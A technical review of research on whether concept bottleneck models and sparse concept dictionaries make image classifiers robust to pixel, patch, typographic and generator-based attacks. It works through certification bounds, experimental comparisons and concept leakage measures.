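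Researchers disagree about what a large residual contains. SpLiCE's codes classified images almost as well as the original CLIP vectors but often rebuilt those vectors no more closely than a dictionary of random directions did. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the missing part is mostly meaningless noise. Zhao and colleagues regard it as lost information, in which case discarding $r$ would hurt clean accuracy. Results on ImageNet give some support to Zhao and colleagues' view. Bhalla and colleagues found that one- and two-word phrases described many of its animal species poorly, and that adding the class names to the dictionary improved accuracy considerably. That fix is risky for a defense because if "red-breasted merganser" is itself an entry, an attack can push the image toward that class without changing any concepts for beaks or feathers.

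Performance also depends on how the concept list was made. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced their vocabulary with one that earlier researchers had generated with language models, accuracy and reconstruction both became significantly worse. They tested this on clean photographs from CIFAR-100, and SSCD's dictionary may be better suited to its task. Still, a designer should check a machine-written list on clean images before relying on it.

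Another option is to learn the dictionary from data and name its entries afterwards. Zhao and colleagues extracted 50 directions from CLIP's image vectors, rotated them so that each image would use only a few, and removed those that corresponded to backgrounds. On Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water scenes, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 38.1% to 60.7%. Rebuilding the image vectors from all 50 directions gave only 39.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from removing the background directions. No attacker chose these backgrounds, but the comparison supports giving irrelevant content its own dictionary entries and then removing them.

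*Sparse autoencoders* learn larger dictionaries. These networks are trained to rewrite a model's internal activations using a few features out of many. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes general dictionaries learned from ImageNet and task-specific ones learned from celebrity faces or the Waterbirds dataset. The general dictionaries are more likely to have features for things an attacker might add.

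In a typographic attack, the attacker puts readable text into the picture, for example by sticking a label with the wrong name on an object. A dictionary made of phrase vectors could be especially vulnerable to this, since writing "feathers" on a photograph may add weight to the concept "feathers". SpLiCE's code for one example photograph included the words on a sign. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) uses a learned dictionary to find the components of CLIP that respond to text and suppresses them. This restored object recognition under typographic attack in five versions of CLIP, while general classification accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

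### What sparsity can guarantee

In some cases, mathematicians can prove that an edit below a certain size will not change the label. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, did this for the objective given above followed by a linear head. Their proof relies on how far the unused concepts are from entering the code. The optimizer leaves a concept at zero as long as its match with the residual stays below $\lambda$. The encoder gap $\tau_s$ is the smallest remaining distance to $\lambda$ after setting aside the $s$ concepts closest to it. The label cannot change under any edit of length $\nu$ or less if

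$$\nu \le \min\left\{\frac{\tau_s}{2},\; \frac{\rho_x\sqrt{1-\eta_s}}{c_W}\right\}.$$

Here $\rho_x$ is the winning class's lead, $c_W$ measures how much the head's weights differ between classes, and $\eta_s$ grows with the overlap between concept vectors. This overlap does further harm because it usually shrinks the encoder gap.

For the brown dog, white fur's match with the clean residual is $0.6\lambda$, so the gap with one active concept is $0.4\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the guarantee for a one-concept code covers edits up to length 0.04, less than a tenth of the snow edit. In general, the certified length cannot exceed $\lambda/2$. A larger $\lambda$ raises this limit but gives the head a cruder description. On handwritten digits, with a learned dictionary of 256 vectors, Sulam and colleagues certified about as many images as randomized smoothing does, with much less computation.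 Randomized smoothing is a standard technique that classifies many noisy copies of each input.

Dictionaries with many more concepts than dimensions are also vulnerable because their concepts overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial inputs to the overlap that arises when a network packs many features into few dimensions. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features so that their contributions add up to a feature that is not there. For example, if ten features each overlap with "white fur" by 0.6, activating each by just 0.05 would add 0.3 to "white fur" in total. In the classical theory of sparse recovery, such interference stays small with high probability under random conditions, but an attacker deliberately chooses the least favorable combination.

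Another kind of guarantee comes from making the detectors sparse instead of the code. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarizes images by the directions along which they vary most, and each direction usually depends on every pixel. Sparse PCA limits each direction to a small set of pixels. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, proved that for a two-class linear head with weights $u$ on top of a projection $W$, no pixel attack can change the answer if its limit $\varepsilon$ is below

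$$\varepsilon^\star_\infty(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\|W^\top u\|_1},$$

where $m(x)$ is the margin by which the correct class wins. A single direction shows why sparsity helps. The digit images have 784 pixels, and Steunou and colleagues kept about 5% of the weights in each direction, or 39 pixels. If a direction has length 1, its absolute weights can sum to at most $\sqrt{784} = 28$ when it uses every pixel, but only to about 6.3 when it uses 39. An attacker who can change each pixel by $\varepsilon$ can therefore move the summary by up to $28\varepsilon$ in the dense case and $6.3\varepsilon$ in the sparse one.

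The experiments support this for pixel attacks. Under a one-step attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about a tenth of the brightness range, a digit classifier built on PCA fell below 80% accuracy, while one built on sparse PCA stayed above 95%. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the sparse PCA classifier reached about 70%, and the PCA classifier's accuracy was close to chance.

Steunou and colleagues claim a similar benefit for attacks limited by their total ($\ell_2$) length, but their argument is weaker there. PCA's directions are perpendicular unit vectors, which already give the lowest worst-case bound possible with unit vectors, so sparsity cannot reduce it. In their tests with such attacks on digits, the two methods did about equally well until the attacks became larger. They acknowledge that sparsity does not guarantee a large margin $m(x)$. The exact certificates also do not cover the small nonlinear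 networks in their experiments.

None of this transfers directly to a filter built on CLIP. A phrase vector uses all 512 of CLIP's numbers, and each can depend on the whole image. The certificate by Sulam and colleagues would cover changes to $z$, but an attacker changes pixels, and a tiny change to the pixels can change $z$ a lot.

### Pixel attacks as sums of concepts

In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) measured how far and in which directions pixel attacks move a network's internal representation. They attacked five image classifiers with PGD and two related methods, producing 42,000 adversarial images across eight classes, and also tested visible patches. The disturbance grew from layer to layer. In the last layers of two networks, the cosine similarity between clean and attacked representations dropped to almost 0.2. Two vectors of length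 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.2 are about 1.26 apart, while the certificate for $\lambda = 0.2$ cannot cover a distance above 0.1. These networks were not CLIP, but the comparison indicates that such a small certified distance may offer little protection.

Mikriukov and colleagues subtracted each clean representation from its attacked counterpart and applied PCA to the differences. In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, 2.7% of the 2,048 components accounted for half of the variation that PGD caused, and 23.7% accounted for 90% of it. In the smaller ResNet-18, the same shares required 11.5% and 58.3% of the 512 components. The perturbations are therefore concentrated in some directions, but not in just a few.

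A few components were nevertheless enough to reproduce the attacks. The researchers split the perturbations into three non-negative components and moved the clean representation along one component at a time. In every case they show, at least one component raised the network's confidence in the attacker's chosen class and lowered its confidence in the true one. Attacks aimed at "taxi" had similar components whether they started from an animal, a fruit or another vehicle, and different attack methods also produced similar components.

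This casts doubt on the hope that pixel noise will fall into the residual. The noise looks meaningless to a person, but it moves the network's activations toward features of the target class. If the direction for "taxi" overlaps with named concepts such as "yellow" or "car door", a concept filter would pass part of the attack on to the head. Mikriukov and colleagues did not test for that overlap. Their "concepts" are recurring directions that need not mean anything to a person, and one that appeared after an attack had no clear interpretation. An attacker who knows the dictionary could also target its vectors directly. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026), almost empty images optimized to match captions of ordinary photographs received high CLIP similarity scores with those captions.

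### Masking stickers by their concepts

Concepts can also show a defender where an attack is. In a patch attack, the attacker fully controls a small region of the image, for instance by putting a printed sticker on an object. In *Concept-Based Masking*, Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues (2025) look for the region that contributes most to the classifier's answer and blur it.

The defense starts with CRAFT, an existing tool that splits a classifier's internal activations into concepts for each class and ranks them by their influence on the output. For each new image, the defense maps where the predicted class's two most influential concepts appear and blurs the top 5% of pixels on each map. The classifier then labels the blurred image. If a sticker has caused the classifier to predict "parachute", the strongest evidence for that class is probably the sticker, so the defense does not need to know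 the sticker's size or position.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested the filter with a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They measured robust accuracy only on images whose patches had fooled the undefended classifier, so that classifier scores zero. They compared the filter with PatchCleanser, a leading defense that masks parts of the image and combines the resulting predictions.

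| Defense | Clean accuracy | Patch covers 1% | Patch covers 2% | Patch covers 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PatchCleanser | 96.9% | 92.2% | 91.2% | 90.3% |
| Concept-based masking | 97.9% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 95.9% |

The lead over PatchCleanser is hard to interpret because Mehrotra and colleagues ran PatchCleanser with three masks instead of its usual six. They did this to make the comparison fairer, since PatchCleanser normally needs to know the patch size, but the change may have weakened PatchCleanser. They also did not compare concepts with a simpler heat map of influential pixels, so the concepts may not be responsible for the result.

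The blurred area must be large enough to cover the patch. Blurring 1% of pixels per concept gave 52.1% robust accuracy against patches covering 3% of the image. Blurring 10% raised this to 97.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 99.6% to 95.6%. Using more concepts also removed more of the real object. At 10% blur, going from one concept to five lowered clean accuracy from 97.0% to 91.2%.

On a clean image, the method blurs the best evidence for the correct answer. Imagenette's classes look very different from one another, so a classifier can usually still identify the image from what is left. The same blur would probably reduce accuracy more on a set of 200 bird species, where two species may differ only in the beak. Mehrotra and colleagues also did not test a patch designed to keep its own pixels out of the most influential concepts, though they name this as a likely way around the defense.

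## Comparing the model with and without the bottleneck

Like the masking defense by Mehrotra and colleagues, a CBM needs a control, in this case a similar model that does not use concepts. If a CBM withstands an attack that defeats an ordinary network, the concepts may be the reason. The cause may also be a difference in backbone (the large pretrained part of the network) or layer width, or the attack may suit one model better.

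### Building the control models

Koh and colleagues trained several networks that make good controls, although they did not attack any of them. Their standard model has the same two parts as the CBM, including the layer of 112 units, but it is trained without the concept labels, so comparing the two keeps the layer's width constant. A second control has no narrow layer. A third, the multitask network, learns to predict the concepts as a side task, but it can predict the label without relying on them.

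Comparing the CBM with the multitask network separates two possible causes of robustness. Training on concept labels might make the backbone's features more robust, or predicting the label only from the concepts might block the attack. If the multitask network resists attacks as well as the CBM does, the bottleneck itself adds no protection.

With these models, a fair test has four steps:

1. Train every model on the same images from the same pretrained backbone. Repeat the training with several random seeds, because two runs of the same design can differ.
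2. Attack each model separately through its own gradients, with the same limit $\varepsilon$ and the same number of steps. Images made to fool one network often fail against another, so reusing them would favor the model that the attack ignored.
3. Confirm that the attack breaks the ordinary network. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defenses, recommends this along with removing parts of the defense in turn. It also suggests trying at least 10,000 random changes per image. If random noise succeeds more often than the attack, something is wrong with the attack.
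4. Report accuracy at every $\varepsilon$, including zero. On clean CUB images, the standard model by Koh and colleagues mislabeled 17.5% of the birds and the sequential CBM 24.3%, so the CBM starts almost 7 points behind. Counting only the images that both models label correctly removes this head start, but it may leave mostly easy images.

### Results under pixel attacks

Rasheed and colleagues compared a sequential CBM, a joint CBM and an ordinary network that had the same architecture and differed only in training. For CUB, they used an ImageNet-pretrained Inception-v3 network with 112 concepts and a single-layer label head. They attacked the models with PGD, assuming the attacker had full access to them.

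| Dataset | Training | Attack limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Normal | None, and 0.0005 to 0.001 | Ordinary network ahead |
| CUB | Normal | 0.005 | Sequential CBM ahead of the ordinary network by 10.7 points and of the joint CBM by 9.03 |
| Concept MNIST | Normal | Above 0.1 | Sequential CBM ahead of the ordinary network by 3.67 points and of the joint CBM by 2.15 |
| CUB | Adversarial | Various | Ordinary network ahead of the CBMs by about 9 points |
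| Concept MNIST | Adversarial | Various | Ordinary network slightly ahead |

The sequential CBM's leads over the model without a bottleneck after normal training are the main evidence that a bottleneck helps against pixel attacks. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that the joint model does worse than the sequential one because joint training lets fragile features reach the label head.

The attacks on CUB made only very small changes to the images. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, a limit of 0.005 is a little over one of the 255 brightness levels, or about a sixth of the common limit of 8/255. A limit of 0.001 is about a quarter of one level, and saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit format would erase a change that small. The 10.7-point lead is sizable, but it is weak evidence of how the models would compare under attacks of the usual strength.

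Concept MNIST is also a weak test, because the first concept on its list is the digit itself. The dataset consists of handwritten digits, with further labels for properties such as curved lines and closed loops. Because the digit is a concept, the concept predictor of a sequential CBM learns to recognize it directly, and the head can output that prediction. The experiment shows what happens when a digit classifier also learns some shape labels, but not whether a description made only of shapes filters out an attack.

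Rasheed and colleagues also varied the number of concepts on this dataset. Under attack, the ordinary network had the lowest accuracy at every number of concepts. The joint CBM did about as badly until they added the fourth concept, when its accuracy jumped above the sequential CBM's. Its accuracy then rose and fell as they added more. They conclude that some concepts help more than others, but chance differences between training runs could produce similar swings.

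Adversarial training reversed the ranking. On CUB, the adversarially trained ordinary network was also more robust to attack strengths not used in training. It stayed ahead under two other attacks: DeepFool, which repeatedly steps toward the nearest decision boundary, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. On Concept MNIST, the joint CBM did best against Carlini–Wagner at all but one setting, while the ordinary network led against DeepFool until $\varepsilon$ exceeded 0.1.

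The proposed explanation is that an ordinary network can adjust any of its features during adversarial training, whereas a CBM has to keep its fixed list of concepts. This is plausible. On this evidence, a designer who already plans to use adversarial training has no reason to add a bottleneck for robustness. The comparison also lacked a multitask network, so the sequential CBM's advantage before adversarial training may come from the concept labels rather than the bottleneck.

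### Why discarding information does not reduce sensitivity

The argument by Rasheed and colleagues that discarding irrelevant variation must shrink the gradient is circular, as explained earlier. With $g$ as the concept predictor and $f$ as the label head, the chain rule provides only an upper limit on the gradient:

$$\|\nabla_x f(g(x))\| \;\le\; \|J_g(x)\|\,\|\nabla_c f(c)\|,$$

where $J_g$ contains the rates at which each concept value changes with each pixel.

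The gradient can grow when a model discards information. For example, suppose two bird species differ in two measurements, each between 0 and 1. Wing-stripe contrast, $x_1$, is 0.52 in species A and 0.48 in species B. Belly brightness, $x_2$, ranges from 0.8 to 1 in species A and from 0 to 0.2 in species B.

- The ordinary model uses the score $s = x_2$ and answers "A" when $s$ is above 0.5.
- The CBM has one concept, "striped wing", with the value $c = 25(x_1 - 0.48)$. This equals 1 for species A and 0 for species B, and the model answers "A" when $c$ is above 0.5.

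Both models label every clean bird correctly. The CBM passes on a single bit, while the ordinary model passes on the exact shade of the belly, including differences within a species that are irrelevant to the label. The CBM therefore filters out irrelevant detail better, but its gradient is 25, compared with 1 for the ordinary model, because its concept predictor must map a difference of 0.04 to the full range from 0 to 1. A change of just over 0.02 in the stripe contrast is enough to make the CBM mislabel a bird, while the ordinary model still labels birds correctly under any change below 0.3.

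A better concept list would include the belly. But a designer can't tell from the size of the list, or from how much information it carries, whether the evidence for each concept is far from the threshold.

Rasheed and colleagues support their argument with mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells about another. They define the information that the concepts filter out as

$$\Delta I = H(Y \mid X, C) - H(Y \mid X),$$

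where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the image is known. The concept values are a function of the image, so anyone who has the image can compute them. Learning them as well removes no further uncertainty. The two terms are equal and $\Delta I$ is always zero, whatever the concept predictor does.

They also rely on the fact that the concepts cannot carry more information about the label than the image does, but this too is true of any layer of any network. The inequality also concerns averages over natural images, so it doesn't cover the unnatural images an attacker chooses.

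*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) gives an example of two networks with identical mutual information but different robustness to noise. Their mutual information is identical because they give the same output for every input that can naturally occur. But one of them changes abruptly just outside those inputs, so a little noise is enough to change its output. Rounding the output to a yes-or-no decision does not remove the problem.

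Mutual information also stays the same when the input is rescaled. The wing stripes would carry the same information about the species whether their contrast differed by 0.04 or by 0.4. *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (2019) adds a separate term, based on Fisher information, that depends on the scale of the input. The paper proves that robustness implies compression in its framework. Rasheed and colleagues need the converse, that compression implies robustness, and the bird example contradicts it.

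Experiments with related models give another reason for caution. Information-bottleneck networks learn a compressed representation without named concepts, and early studies reported that they could be more robust than adversarially trained networks. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021) tested these networks against more varied attacks and concluded that the bottleneck alone is not a strong defense. Misleading gradients, which make an attack fail without making the model robust, had probably inflated the earlier results. Rasheed and colleagues attacked their normally trained models only with PGD, so their CUB result may be inflated for the same reason.

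### Attacking through an image generator

*Interpretable but Fragile* compares the two designs on pictures altered through an image generator rather than by editing pixels directly. It uses StyleGAN for birds and BigGAN for everyday objects, each with an added layer of concept values, which allows two kinds of change. A geometric perturbation shifts the generator's latent code by a distance of up to $\varepsilon$. A semantic perturbation picks $\tau$ concepts at random and switches each from present to absent or the reverse. The generator then produces a new picture, and both classifiers label it.

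The ordinary classifier was a ResNet-50, and the CBM used the same backbone, so any difference between them must come from the concept layer and the head. The CBM was post-hoc, meaning it computed concepts from the features of a trained network without changing that network. It used the 15 most frequent concepts in CUB for birds and all 18 attributes of RIVAL-10 for objects. RIVAL-10 contains about 26,000 photographs in ten classes like those of CIFAR-10.

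The team kept only generated pictures that both classifiers labeled the same way, and treated the shared label as correct. Both classifiers therefore start at 100% accuracy, although some of the shared labels may be wrong. The main measure is the prediction flip rate, the percentage of pictures whose predicted label changes, averaged over five random sets of 200 pictures.

On birds, the CBM had the higher flip rate at every strength of both perturbations.

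| Perturbation of bird pictures | Flip rate, ordinary | Flip rate, CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Latent shift, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Latent shift, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| Latent shift, $\varepsilon = 0.8$ | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| 1 concept switched | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| 5 concepts switched | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| 10 concepts switched | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The gaps are small. After the team corrected for making nine comparisons, only the gap for five switched concepts remained statistically significant. The test accounts only for the choice of pictures, so another training run could give a different result. On RIVAL-10, neither model changed its answer more than about 6% of the time, and their rates were practically equal.

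The number of switched concepts did not fully explain the label flips. A latent shift of 0.5 switched 3.15 concepts on average and changed 87.8% of the CBM's labels, while directly switching five concepts changed 80.1%. The flip rate was more closely related to how far the CBM's predicted concept values moved. This fits the earlier observation that many small shifts in soft values can change the label without making any concept wrong.

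### Certificates for latent shifts and concept switches

Random perturbations can miss the worst case, so the team also computed certificates with randomized smoothing. For latent shifts, the method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the latent code 1,000 times and takes the most common label. If the winning class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no shift shorter than

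$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the smoothed answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.10$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the certified radius is $0.05 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.13$.

The ordinary model had larger certificates on the bird pictures at every noise level. At $\sigma = 0.10$, its average radius was 0.103 and the CBM's was 0.092. The smoothed ordinary model also kept the reference label for 81.7% of the pictures, compared with 77.2% for the CBM.

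For concept switches, the noise switches each concept with probability $\rho$. Suppose that $\rho = 0.10$ and only two classes compete. Noise leaves any particular concept alone in 90% of the copies, but if an attacker switches that concept first, only 10% of the copies still show its original value. The guarantee has to assume the worst, namely that the winner took its votes from the unswitched copies first. A winner with a share $p$ of the votes above 0.9 is then certain to survive one switch only if

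$$0.1 + 9\,(p - 0.9) > 0.5,$$

which means a share above 94.4%. Bird pictures almost never reached such a majority. At $\rho = 0.10$, the average certified number of switches was 0.002 for the ordinary model and 0.001 for the CBM, so on average fewer than one picture in each set of 200 had any guarantee at all. On RIVAL-10, both models averaged about 1.8 switches.

The team ran the same kind of test on PixPNet, an interpretable classifier that compares parts of a picture with learned examples. Its predictions also changed more often than the ordinary network's in all four settings tested on birds.

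### A stronger attack gives a mixed result

The ranking changed when the team replaced random perturbations with APGD, a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically. The attack backpropagates gradients through the classifier and the generator to either the latent code or the generator's concept values.

| APGD attack on bird pictures | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, CBM |
|---|---|---|
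| Latent code, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code, $\varepsilon = 0.03$ | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Concept values, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 72.0% | 60.5% |
| Concept values, $\varepsilon = 0.03$ | 44.0% | 41.0% |

The CBM resisted latent-space attacks better than the ordinary classifier did, but concept-space attacks worse. *Interpretable but Fragile* attributes both results to the bottleneck layer, which it says dampens geometric changes but also gives attackers a new target. The claim about a new target calls for caution, because the attack changes concept values in the generator, not in the CBM, and the ordinary classifier receives the same edited pictures.

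The evidence for the two effects is also uneven. All the accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that the test used 200 pictures. If so, the 15.5-point lead under the stronger latent attack is 31 pictures, while the 3-point deficit under the stronger concept attack is only six and could easily be due to chance. The 11.5-point deficit under the weaker concept attack is more convincing.

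Oddly, the CBM is more sensitive than the ordinary model to random latent noise, yet it withstands a deliberate latent attack more often. The two findings are compatible, since a certificate gives only a minimum level of robustness and random noise rarely points in the worst direction. But misleading gradients could produce the same pattern, and the team ran only one attack. Smoothing raised robust accuracy for both models, to 33.5% for the CBM and 16.5% for the ordinary model under the stronger latent attack.

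*Interpretable but Fragile* attributes earlier disagreements largely to what each study measured. Rasheed and colleagues counted correct labels, whereas Sinha and colleagues checked whether the concept values stayed stable. A CBM can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Similar classes and longer concept lists

RIVAL-10's classes are easy to tell apart, so the team made the task harder by adding five or ten ImageNet classes, either similar or dissimilar to the original ones, while keeping the same 18 concepts. With ten similar classes, one latent shift changed 9.91% of the ordinary model's labels and 7.37% of the CBM's. With ten dissimilar classes, the CBM's labels changed more often than the ordinary model's, but both rates were below 1%. The team concludes that bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes resemble one another and the designer chooses the concepts carefully.

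The paper's own results with a different backbone weaken this advice. With DenseNet-161 and the ten similar classes, a latent shift of 0.5 changed 9.07% of the ordinary model's labels and 12.24% of the CBM's. Switching ten concepts changed 14.14% and 22.17%, respectively. The CBM also had higher flip rates on CUB, whose 200 classes are similar in that they are all birds.

The length of the concept list had no consistent effect either. The team tested lists of 18, 27 and 36 concepts on RIVAL-10, using a language model to suggest additional ones.

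| Concepts on the list | Flip rate after 10 switches, CBM | Flip rate after 10 switches, ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.74% | 5.79% |
| 27 | 9.29% | 9.42% |
| 36 | 3.11% | 2.65% |

With 27 concepts, the CBM's advantage of 0.13 points is much smaller than the variation of about 0.9 points between sets of pictures. Its disadvantage with 36 concepts is more than twice the corresponding variation. The team suggests that some of the 27 concepts were redundant, so the CBM could absorb changes to them, and that the longer list added correlated concepts that made the CBM's description less stable.

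The ordinary model's flip rate rose and fell in the same way even though it has no concept list, so most of the change must come from the generated pictures. Switching ten concepts also alters more than half of an 18-concept description but little more than a quarter of a 36-concept one. A designer therefore cannot use the rows to decide how many concepts to include, and only the difference between the two models within each row is evidence about the bottleneck.

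All these tests used generated images, and the results may differ for real photographs. A large shift in the latent code, like a switch of several concepts, may turn one species into another, so not every changed label is an error. The team notes that the results do not replace tests with pixel attacks. The post-hoc CBMs left the backbone frozen, so the experiments also did not test whether training the whole network on concepts would make its features more robust.

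## Finding and closing leakage through the concepts

A concept bottleneck leaks when its predicted concept values carry more information than the true concepts do. An attacker may then be able to change the label by altering this extra information, without causing any concept to be predicted incorrectly.

Suppose a model has to tell gulls from bats. Both have wings, so the concept "has wings" should not separate them. After training, however, the concept predictor outputs 0.90 for every bat and 0.95 for every gull. Hard values round both scores to 1, so the head cannot use them to tell the classes apart. With soft values, a head that answers "gull" above 0.925 is right every time. An attacker can then change the answer for a bat to "gull" by raising its score by just over 0.025, while the concept still reads "present". Making the concept read "absent" would take a drop of 0.40, sixteen times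 as far.

### Two forms of leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage with mutual information, $I$, and compares the true concept values $c$ with the predicted values $\hat{c}$.

- Concept-task leakage means that a predicted concept carries more information about the label than the true concept does: $I(\hat{c}_i; y) > I(c_i; y)$. With equal numbers of gulls and bats, the true value of "has wings" carries 0 bits about the class and the predicted value carries 1 bit, which settles it.
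- Inter-concept leakage means that two predicted concepts carry more information about each other than the true ones do: $I(\hat{c}_i; \hat{c}_j) > I(c_i; c_j)$. For example, the score for "striped wing" might run slightly higher whenever the beak is curved.

Inter-concept leakage can help on clean images, because the head can use the other concepts to make up for one that is badly predicted. Under attack it may hurt, since one change to the image can disturb several scores. That would fit the result on traffic signs, where attacking a single attribute also reduced accuracy on the rest.

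### How researchers discovered it

Lockhart and colleagues trace the discovery of leakage to two papers from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues found it in jointly trained CBMs, and Mahinpei and colleagues then found it in sequentially trained ones, whose concept predictor learns without class labels.

Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from just two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". They removed every 3 and 4 from the training and test images so that both concepts were false for every remaining image. The model should have done no better than chance, but it was right about 69% of the time.

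When Lockhart and colleagues ran a version of this experiment, soft values gave 67.3% accuracy and hard values 50.5%. They explain the gap geometrically. A simple concept predictor computes a weighted sum of its inputs and squashes it into a probability. Digits that look different get different sums, so their scores for "is a 4" differ slightly even when all are close to zero. The head can learn which tiny scores go with odd digits. Training doesn't have to encourage this, because the scores preserve some of the structure of the images.

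### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues turn the two definitions into scores between 0 and 1. The concept-task leakage score (CTL) divides the surplus information by the total uncertainty about the label, $H(y)$:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

For "has wings" in the example, this is $(1 - 0)/1 = 1$, the highest possible value. The inter-concept leakage score (ICL) does the same for pairs of concepts. It first divides the information that two values share by the geometric mean of their uncertainties, $\bar{I}(a, b) = I(a; b)/\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}$, and then takes the surplus:

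$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; \bar{I}(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - \bar{I}(c_i, c_j)\big).$$

A model's overall scores are averages over its concepts and pairs of concepts.

Leakage may not show up at all in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs on computer-generated pictures of shapes, and both predicted every concept and label correctly. When the predicted concept values were replaced with the true ones, one model did as well as a head trained on true concepts. The other fell 67 percentage points short because its head relied on extra information in the predicted values. CTL and ICL both distinguished the two models. Across a range of CBMs trained on CUB, this shortfall had a correlation of 0.72 with CTL and 0.67 with ICL.

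*Measuring What Matters*, a set of synthetic tests from 2026, compares four architectures on drawings of fictional robots. The models sort the robots into two types by their body parts, using a concept list that lacks some foot shapes. A concept embedding model (CEM) passes a vector for each concept to the head instead of a single number. ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors. ECBM learns to detect the concepts and predict the label from one shared encoding of the image.

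| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy when given its own rounded concept predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

ECBM has almost no leakage because it predicts the label directly from the image until someone corrects a concept. Its concept values carry no extra information about the label, but they don't filter the input, so a pixel attack could change the predicted label without changing them. A designer therefore needs to check that the label depends on the concepts before trusting a low leakage score. These scores also come from a single training run.

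The last column comes from a separate test in *Measuring What Matters*, which "corrects" a model with its own concept predictions, rounded to present or absent. The predicted concepts stay the same, so any change in accuracy comes from how the model represents them. The plain CBM loses no accuracy, even though its scores leak a little. Its head was trained on true concept labels, so it probably never learned to use the leaked information. CTL measures what information is available to the head, whereas this test is closer to measuring what the head uses. For the CEM and ProbCBM, the correction replaces a whole vector, so their accuracy losses may include other effects.

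Models that get their concept labels from CLIP depend heavily on leakage. On 25 CUB species, correcting every concept in such a model reduced its accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%. The same corrections raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on human labels from 39.6% to 70.6%. This comparison also comes from one run with noisy annotations, but the CLIP-based filters described earlier may have the same problem, since their concept weights are soft values too.

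Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure all the concepts together:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c).$$

The researchers train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true and predicted concepts. If the second does better, the predicted concepts contain information about the label that the true ones lack. On synthetic data, this estimate of leakage generally fell as the researchers reduced the leakage they had built in. It can detect extra information spread over several concepts, which CTL would miss.

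However, the measure cannot detect leakage on the standard version of CUB. The majority vote gives each species a fixed description, and Parisini and colleagues found that a head trained on the full set of true concepts identified every species correctly. $H(y \mid c)$ is therefore zero, so the measure is also zero for every model, no matter how strongly its head depends on small differences in soft values.

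All of these scores concern information about the label or the other concepts. A defender also wants to know whether irrelevant details get through the bottleneck, since an attacker can change those freely. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) tested this on computer-generated scenes in which the task was to name an object's shape. The scene's orientation was irrelevant to the task and was not on the concept list. Even so, the CBM's concept layer removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, about half the 42.7% removed by an ordinary network's internal representation.

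### Side channels around the concepts

Some models are designed to let information bypass the concepts. Their label head computes $f(\hat{c}, \psi(x))$, where $\psi(x)$ denotes features taken from the image without concept labels. A Hybrid CBM adds such features to the concept layer as extra units. Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, use a skip connection that carries features past the concept layer to the output. They built their models for accuracy when training data is scarce, not as a defense.

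The gradient of such a model shows why a side channel is risky:

$$\nabla_x f = J_g^\top \nabla_{\hat{c}} f + J_\psi^\top \nabla_{\psi} f.$$

The term with $J_g$ passes through the concept predictor, and the term with $J_\psi$ passes through the side channel. Even if no attack could change the concept predictor's output, an attacker could still follow the gradient through $\psi$.

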